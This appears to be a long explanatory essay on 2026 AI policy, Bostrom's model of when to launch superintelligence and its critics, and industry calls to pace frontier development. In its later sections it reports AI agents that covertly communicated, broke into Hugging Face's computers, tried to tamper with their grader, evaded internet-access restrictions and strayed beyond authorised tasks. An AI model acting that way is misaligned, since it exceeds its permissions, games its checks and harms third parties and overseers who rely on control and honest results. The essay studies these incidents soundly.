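In November, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Most of its riskier candidates lost, including Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Two linked committees had spent $4.8 million backing Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

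The campaign to stop states from regulating AI has also had mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. The White House proposed a light national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

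Political pressure worked better in Utah. A Republican legislator there proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

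Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic co-author of the leading House bill is rewriting it. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Leading the Future may therefore get the national rules it wants, but with the strictest state laws still in force.

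### What could have moved the date

Most of these fights were over rules that would have little effect on how soon transformative AI arrives. A company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford to publish a safety plan, so the defeat of Utah's bill probably saved such a company very little time. The trade group CCIA, which opposes differing state laws, estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 from a single standard. Most of that would be tax revenue from businesses that adopt AI sooner, and faster adoption is different from faster development of more capable systems.

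Federal policy on data centres could matter more because it affects compute. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. If this and similar measures raised the growth of training compute from 4.5-fold to 5-fold a year, and better methods still made compute three times as effective each year, a five-year timeline would shorten by a little over two months. Even that would be a large effect for permit reform, since the biggest training runs would use about 70% more compute by the end. The true effect is probably smaller, because the supply of chips and grid connections also limits construction and most sites need state and local permission.

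Mechanize worked on the technology directly. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal worth over $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which had about 35 people. Google would hire key staff and license the company's technology to improve its own coding models. Google had completed the deal by September, according to *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage.

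At the rate Christiano guessed for investment in 2023, $1.5 billion would bring AGI forward by a day or two, and by less now that the industry spends far more. But the price is a poor measure of what the staff will achieve, and a few good researchers could matter more than the same money spent on chips. Still, Google could have hired other people or built similar training environments itself, and the deal may have helped it catch up more than it advanced the frontier.

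The campaign could also end up slowing AI. Two-thirds of voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio defeated Republican incumbents partly by appealing to unease about data centres. The industry's donors gave candidates an unpopular opponent to run against, though they didn't create that unease. If the new state governments refuse sites or power connections for data centres, they could delay more compute than the federal permits bring forward.

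## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of the best time to launch superintelligence

Andreessen blamed slowing AI for deaths that AI could have prevented, but he did not estimate how many people faster AI might kill. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to compare the two death tolls. About 62 million people die each year. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so each year of delay might allow tens of millions of preventable deaths, while a disastrous launch might kill eight billion people.

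Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who are alive now. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, so it gives far more weight to preventing extinction.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Some critics of AI development compare it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's life. Bostrom objects that a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die eventually if nothing changes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die on the operating table but can expect to live only a few more months without surgery. The best time to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how long the patient would live afterwards, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

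In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, their yearly risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

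$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, so that people could expect to live 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33%.

One of the paper's tables lists 97% as the "acceptable" risk. When a critic objected, Bostrom answered that the model is meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that people should accept such a risk. The model leaves out, for example, how the benefits are distributed and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. Bostrom also warns in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

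### How long to wait

The simplest model offers only a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom therefore adds time. Safety research cuts the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. These are some of the delays that would give people alive today the longest expected lives:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
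|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Suppose the initial risk is 50%. If research cuts it by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so waiting isn't worth it. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, it falls to about 1% in less than two years, and waiting longer can reduce it very little. A 10% yearly cut gives a much longer delay because each year brings a useful improvement, but the risk takes many years to become small.

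The longest delays come when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years. (One entry in Bostrom's full table seems to be a mistake. It gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but his own formula gives about 31.)

The best time to launch can come while a launch is still very dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best time is after nine years, when the risk is about 19%. By then, another year of research would save fewer people than would die of ordinary causes during that year.

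### A general condition for waiting

A simpler calculation gives similar answers and makes it easier to compare moral views. Let $p$ be the risk of a launch, $g$ the rate at which research reduces it, and $b$ the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance of dying from something else before the launch. The chance of surviving until a launch at time $t$, and then surviving the launch itself, is

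$$e^{-bt}\,(1-p_t).$$

Waiting a little longer lowers $p$ at the rate $g\,p$, which raises the chance of a safe launch by a proportion $g\,p/(1-p)$ a year. Over the same year, other dangers reduce the chance of being there to benefit by $b$. Waiting therefore pays as long as

$$\frac{g\,p}{1-p} > b,$$

and the best time to launch is when $p$ has fallen to $b/(b+g)$.

If $p$ is 20% and $g$ is 10% a year, the left side is $0.1 \times 0.2 / 0.8$, or 2.5% a year. Someone with a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying, and so an average of 40 years left to live, gains nothing by waiting. But if only human extinction counts, and the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1%, the best delay is about 30 years.

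| Background danger | Yearly chance | Launch risk worth accepting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's total for nature, nuclear war and the environment | 0.003% | 0.03% | 65 years |
| All other causes of extinction, as an illustration | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| Share of the world's population that now dies each year | 0.8% | 7% | 10 years |
| Ordinary mortality in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 20% | None |

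Bostrom's table gives a delay of 8.1 months rather than none in the last case, partly because a 10% fall over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of about 10.5%. He also gives some value to the years people live before the launch.

The 0.8% row shows a weakness in Bostrom's model. About 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is about 0.8%, less than a third of the 2.5% rate he uses. His rate assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying every year, but many people alive today are young, and few of them will die in the next decade. His model therefore makes a short delay appear to cause about three times as many deaths as it would at first. With the current death rate, the best delay in this example is about ten years instead of none. The true answer would be slightly shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

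The condition simplifies the launch to a single event that either kills everyone or ends all other danger. It assumes that research reduces the risk at a known, steady rate, although nobody knows how productive safety research will be. It leaves out the value of life before the launch and any loss to future generations from a later start. It also assumes that one decision-maker can choose the date, but competing companies may each launch earlier than would be best for everyone.

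In 2021 Binder published a similar model of humanity's chance of survival, which Bostrom cites. There, too, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain from safety work has fallen to equal the background hazard. Binder pointed out that different actors may use different values of $b$. A government that fears nuclear war might put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1% instead of 0.1%. With $g$ at 10%, it would launch once the risk fell to about 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until the risk fell to 1%. A new safety technique could therefore do harm if it made a launch attractive to that government while the system was still too dangerous for everyone else.

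### How much the extra years are worth

Bostrom's basic model counts a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. He then tries other assumptions, which change the best delay when launch risk falls by 10% a year:

| Assumption | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
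| Same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Same again, with each extra year worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With a 3% discount rate, a year of life counts for about 3% less with each year people must wait for it. The extra centuries of life then count for very little, while the next few decades, which people would lose if they died in a failed launch, are discounted much less. That makes it worth waiting longer for a safer system.

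If life after the launch is better as well as longer, people have more reason to get there soon. Each further improvement matters less, because once the future is much better than the present, the main aim is to reach it alive. With these rates of discounting and safety progress, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%. Discounting otherwise favors a later launch, but if life afterwards is much better, it can favor an earlier one, because impatient people want that life to start sooner.

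Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. In the last row, a life twice as long is therefore only about 1.7 times as valuable, a figure based on studies in health economics. But with an initial risk of 50%, the best time to launch is still when the chance of killing everyone is about 21%. Anyone who finds this outrageous probably rejects the assumption that only the lives of people alive today count.

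### Who gains from an early launch

People of different ages and states of health would prefer different launch dates. If the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic formula implies that someone who expects to live five more years should accept a launch once the risk is below about 65%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. People with miserable lives also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

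Prioritarian ethical views give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom says the best launch date is earlier on these views, because the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from hurrying. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks this doesn't fully make up for their higher death rates.

A possible objection is that people have had a full life by about seventy and gain little from living much longer. If so, the best launch date would be much later, since an early launch would risk the normal lifespans of the young for little benefit to the old. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because old people today often suffer from illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining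 year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that anyone would value a thousandth year as much as an eightieth.

Critics also objected that the models assume everyone gets the longer life. Suppose a successful launch extends the lives of only 10% of people to 1,400 years and leaves the rest with 40. Average life expectancy is then 176 years, and the 97% threshold falls to 77%. If only 1% of people benefit, the threshold falls to 25%. People who will not receive the treatment lose from any launch risk at all, even when the average person gains. Bostrom accepts that the country or company that builds superintelligence might gain more than others, but considers this outside the scope of his paper.

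### Moving quickly, then pausing

Like Stein-Perlman, Bostrom thinks safety researchers will learn more once they can test the finished system and use its help. He expects the risk to fall very quickly for a few months, then more slowly as researchers run out of easy problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next year. If the risk starts at 50%, it is about 30% when AGI arrives and 15% after a pause of 1.3 years, which is the best time to launch in the model. If it starts at 20%, the best pause is only 3.6 months, and the risk at launch is about 8%.

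In the model, it is often best to bring AGI forward as well. In the example with an initial risk of 20%, people would do best to build AGI immediately, if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch four years earlier than otherwise, at a risk of about 10% instead of 8%. In 2023, Altman wanted an early start because he thought it would make AI safer. In this example, an early start makes AI more dangerous, but fewer of the people alive today die before it arrives.

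Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then be ready to slow down before fully deploying it. The late pause is worthwhile if researchers learn much more from the finished system than from weaker ones. Hurrying beforehand makes sense only if the lives saved by succeeding earlier outweigh the lost safety work, so someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction could accept the pause and reject the hurry.

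The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. The pause should be shorter if AI just short of AGI makes biological weapons or war more likely, and it could be longer if medicine improves. Bostrom imagines people learning that treatments will slow ageing by 90% within five years, without AGI. They could then wait fifty years with less risk of death than they now face in ten. In the scenario with an initial risk of 50%, if mortality fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old when AGI arrived, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to about six.

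### What safety tests add

In Bostrom's models so far, the decision-maker knows the risk and how it will fall. In a further model, the decision-maker doesn't know the risk when AGI arrives, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and developers repeatedly test the system. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems, because these keep failing, but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

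Tests let people set a rule for what evidence would justify a launch instead of choosing a date in advance. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where AGI is already available, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because people can launch sooner when a system passes. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to delay when a system fails.

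### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead by pausing, because this requires no new regulator and nobody has to lift a ban at the end.

A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt military work and so move AI research into less open and more dangerous projects. An international ban would leave fewer places for that research to continue, but it could become permanent. Bostrom suggests this could happen without anyone intending it. The officials who decide each year whether to lift the ban will probably be neither very old nor very sick, so they may always prefer to wait a few more years.

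Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. They are good reasons to plan carefully how a pause would end. But we can't conclude from them that a pause would do more harm than good without comparing them with the risk it removes.

### When faster economic growth lowers risk

Economists have studied the related question of how much danger people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises, Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to use AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The answer depends greatly on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

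Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People now value a year of life at six times a year's income. Using AI remains worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's income, because at that point a 10% rise in income only just makes up for a 1% risk of extinction. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

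Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra income does, since a rich person with little use for more money still wants to live. Longer life is also the benefit that produces Bostrom's high thresholds.

Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a more surprising result in 2020, which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell. He suggested that humanity is in a dangerous period in which it can build technologies capable of destroying it but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they care more about staying alive and less about buying things, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth could therefore end this period sooner and lower the total risk, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

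Whether this works depends on what happens to the yearly risk. Suppose the dangerous period lasts 40 years at the normal rate of growth, with a 0.5% chance of extinction each year. The total risk is about 18%. If growth is twice as fast, the period lasts only 20 years:

| Yearly risk with growth twice as fast | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Doubles to 1% | 18% |
| Quadruples to 2% | 33% |

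Doubling the speed of development reduces total risk only if the yearly risk less than doubles. This would be true if most of the danger were state risk, which depends on how long the period lasts. If most of it were transition risk from inventing each new technology, people would face the same total risk in half the time, or a greater risk if they also took less care with each invention.

The argument also depends on faster growth bringing safety sooner. Growth probably does so if safety comes from wealth, through better hospitals or stronger defences. But if alignment takes twenty years of research however rich people are, faster growth brings superintelligence closer without speeding up the research that would make it safe. Aschenbrenner's result is therefore a better argument for general prosperity than for faster AI development.

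### Should future people count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores future generations. The omission surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, which gives great weight to the many people who might live in the far future. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in technological progress could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction.

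Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, describes the central idea of a person-affecting view as the claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Some philosophers hope this idea will avoid a conclusion that follows from simply adding up everybody's happiness, which is that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Others have criticised the idea severely. It implies that the loss of all future generations would not make extinction any worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

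Bostrom told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks people may have to weigh several moral views together, so working out what each implies separately is useful. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but set it aside and might never do it.

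Haggstrom anticipated a defence like this, complaining that the paper lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, if challenged, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom's reply is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker defence of "swift to harbor", because a politician could easily repeat that advice without mentioning that it considers only people alive today.

Giving future people even a little weight changes the answer considerably. Suppose the initial risk of extinction is 50% and falls by 5% a year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, launching after about nine years, when the risk is 32%, maximizes life expectancy. A critic suggested considering people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. They could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

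The critics and Bostrom also disagree about how much people care about the distant future. One critic pointed out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on present citizens and often leave debts to later generations. Both points seem right, but neither settles the matter, because people can care much more about themselves than about their descendants and still refuse a one-in-five chance of ending humanity.

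### Consent and other objections

One critic compared Bostrom's gamble, accepting a 97% chance that everyone dies, with killing 97% of humanity for certain and giving the remaining 3% very long lives. The simplest model gives both choices the same value because average life expectancy is the same. Nearly everyone would find the killing monstrous, yet the gamble seems worse because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

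Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the average results are the same. He added that the killing would give survivors and victims very unequal lives. Both distinctions are reasonable, but neither explains why a gamble that will probably end humanity should be acceptable. On that point, he relies on his earlier answer that the simplest model isn't meant to show what is acceptable.

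Haggstrom's main remaining objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life. He considers it unacceptably paternalistic to risk their lives on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but he does not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a complete ban.

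A majority that chose delay would also be deciding for people who will die before superintelligence arrives, some of whom would rather take the risk of launching sooner. But delay leaves those people with dangers they already face, while a launch imposes a new danger on billions of people who may have refused it. That seems a good reason to hold those who want to launch to a higher standard.

Other critics argued that the models leave out bad outcomes besides death. A superintelligence that obeyed a few cruel people could trap everyone else in lives worse than death. If such outcomes are at all likely, people should wait until the risk is lower than the level at which Bostrom's formulas favor launching.

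Several also objected that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Bostrom examines what would happen if death rates fell before a launch, but doesn't estimate how likely that is in the next few decades. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving bodies for later revival, would make a longer delay better for people alive today. He was not very hopeful about either, because longevity research had been slow and hardly anyone had chosen preservation. But he thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, and he saw this as another reason to make any pause as late as possible.

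## The 2026 call to pace the frontier, and why companies find it hard to stop alone

Bostrom liked the idea of a leading company using up its lead by pausing. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed a letter explaining why none of those companies was likely to do so. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to help make it possible for everyone to slow down together.

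### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Their only request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

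The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, so an employee could sign it while thinking that a slowdown would be premature or might never be needed. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a large part of why so many people signed.

The call had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. A tally on the first evening, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the share of employees who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind.

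Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter too weak. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubted that the "security measures" in the letter could contain a superintelligence that improves itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought, probably correctly, that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.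 But the soft wording means a government could grant the request by funding some research on verification, without ever slowing AI development.

"Pacing" can also mean fast progress. Dean Ball, who signed the letter and works at OpenAI, said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the policy researcher Samuel Hammond, who expects fully automated research to produce, at least once a day, a jump in capability that now takes three to six months. If Hammond is right, limiting companies to one such jump a month would slow them drastically compared with what they could do, but AI would still improve three to six times faster than in 2026.

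### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He later wrote that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By January 2026, he said he would prefer to slow down if his competitors did too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

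On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

His other reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

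He gives no calculation for the six to twelve months, so the figure is best read as an informed guess. A less alarming interpretation of the incident is that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, since it had trained models for months without noticing that they shared what amounted to a message board. A company can fix poor monitoring without slowing down, but it has to find the gaps first. If a new generation of models arrives every few weeks, engineers have less time to find those gaps before the next generation can exploit them.

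Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided that researchers use it to study alignment. He thinks current models are good enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, which is also why Stein-Perlman valued late months more than early ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, listed more uses for the time, including developing better methods for understanding what happens inside a model, building a well-funded and experienced profession of independent auditors, and strengthening defences against engineered diseases.

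Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
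3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits.

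For the third step, Amodei described four levels of agreement, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. The third level would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its AI's successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions.

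### How companies and governments responded

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. A day later he said companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors test one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, linked the essay to his own plan for a standards body that would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports.

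Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to a September report by ETV Bharat.

This support committed the companies to very little delay. Altman's promise was concrete, but evaluators slow a company down only if somebody acts on what they find. None of the executives named a limit on how fast their company would progress.

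Within three days of the essay's publication, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", said that "whoever wins AI wins", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a Cold War tactic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given critics in China some grounds for this, because he wanted tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation along with the slowdown.

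Both governments did somewhat more than these replies suggested. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies would have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. Four days earlier, Washington had announced the dialogue with Beijing that preceded November's meeting in Shenzhen, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. Talks and incident reports may make a later agreement easier, but no one has reported that they have delayed any AI system.

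### Self-interest and stronger demands

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doesn't trust Amodei to set its speed. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a rule that slowed every company equally would preserve its lead. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues, like Andreessen, that such rules keep smaller competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

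These are good reasons not to let the companies write the rules in private. They tell us little about whether a slowdown would reduce risk, since a leading company could gain from a rule that everyone else also needs. An exemption that covered only safety limits, with a public official present at the talks, would be much harder to abuse than a general one.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that bank supervisors have influence because the state can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator whom a company has invited in has no such power. Evaluators may also hesitate to report something embarrassing when they have a lot of money to lose. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.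 Amodei also wants the government to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would partly answer Karpf's objection if the law gave evaluators a way to stop a dangerous project.

In August Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, demanding in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg that they pause at once, as their companies had promised to do. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. In 2025 OpenAI said it would halt development of AI that reached a "critical" level of danger until strong safeguards were in place, and Meta made a similar promise.

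Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause by the time Sanders quoted it. Semafor reported that under a policy that took effect in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was founded for the sake of safety, yet it found that it could not keep a promise to stop alone, which is the difficulty the employees described in July.

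### What the companies actually stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some work in 2026. The details below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters, the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and concern about the hacking ability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra |
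| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August by OpenAI's account, though The Indian Express described it as reportedly still on hold in mid-September | The same |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and training in higher-risk simulated environments | Several weeks for the training, announced on 31 August | Its own models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests |
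| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From late September, with no end date | An agent in training had got round restrictions on internet access |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |

The August pauses probably didn't move the frontier's date by much. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the two weeks of lost training delayed it by perhaps two weeks. If the largest run was still on hold in mid-September, a later model may have been delayed by a few more weeks. A pause at one company also delays the frontier only until a rival reaches the same point. If OpenAI is one week ahead and pauses for two, a rival builds the first model of a given capability one week later than OpenAI would have. The leading American companies seemed to be within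 two months of one another at the end of 2025, so even a much longer pause by one of them might have delayed the frontier by only a few weeks.

The pause in late September was broader and could have mattered more, but its effect depends on how long it lasted. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model from the public, which reduces misuse and may cost OpenAI revenue, but it would slow the next model only if OpenAI also stopped its own researchers from using Astra.

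These cases show that a company will sometimes stop without an agreement. In each case, the company stopped after something had gone wrong in its own systems, when continuing might have led to another attack and a lot of legal trouble. It is harder to stop because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared and that a rival would also create.

### Two firms and a growing danger

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) try to explain why companies find it hard to stop alone. In their model, two firms improve their own versions of the same technology. Each firm's profits rise as its own version improves and fall as its rival's does. While development continues, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. The hazard rate $\lambda$ depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. A firm that stops can't start again. Once both have stopped, the danger ends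 and they keep earning money from what they have built.

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped gains by continuing as long as

$$\text{growth in its own profits from further development} > \lambda.$$

For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25%. Suppose also that the risk of disaster starts at 5% a year and grows by about half each year. Both firms continue for 5.8 years, until the risk reaches 50% a year. By then, the chance that a disaster has happened is 68%.

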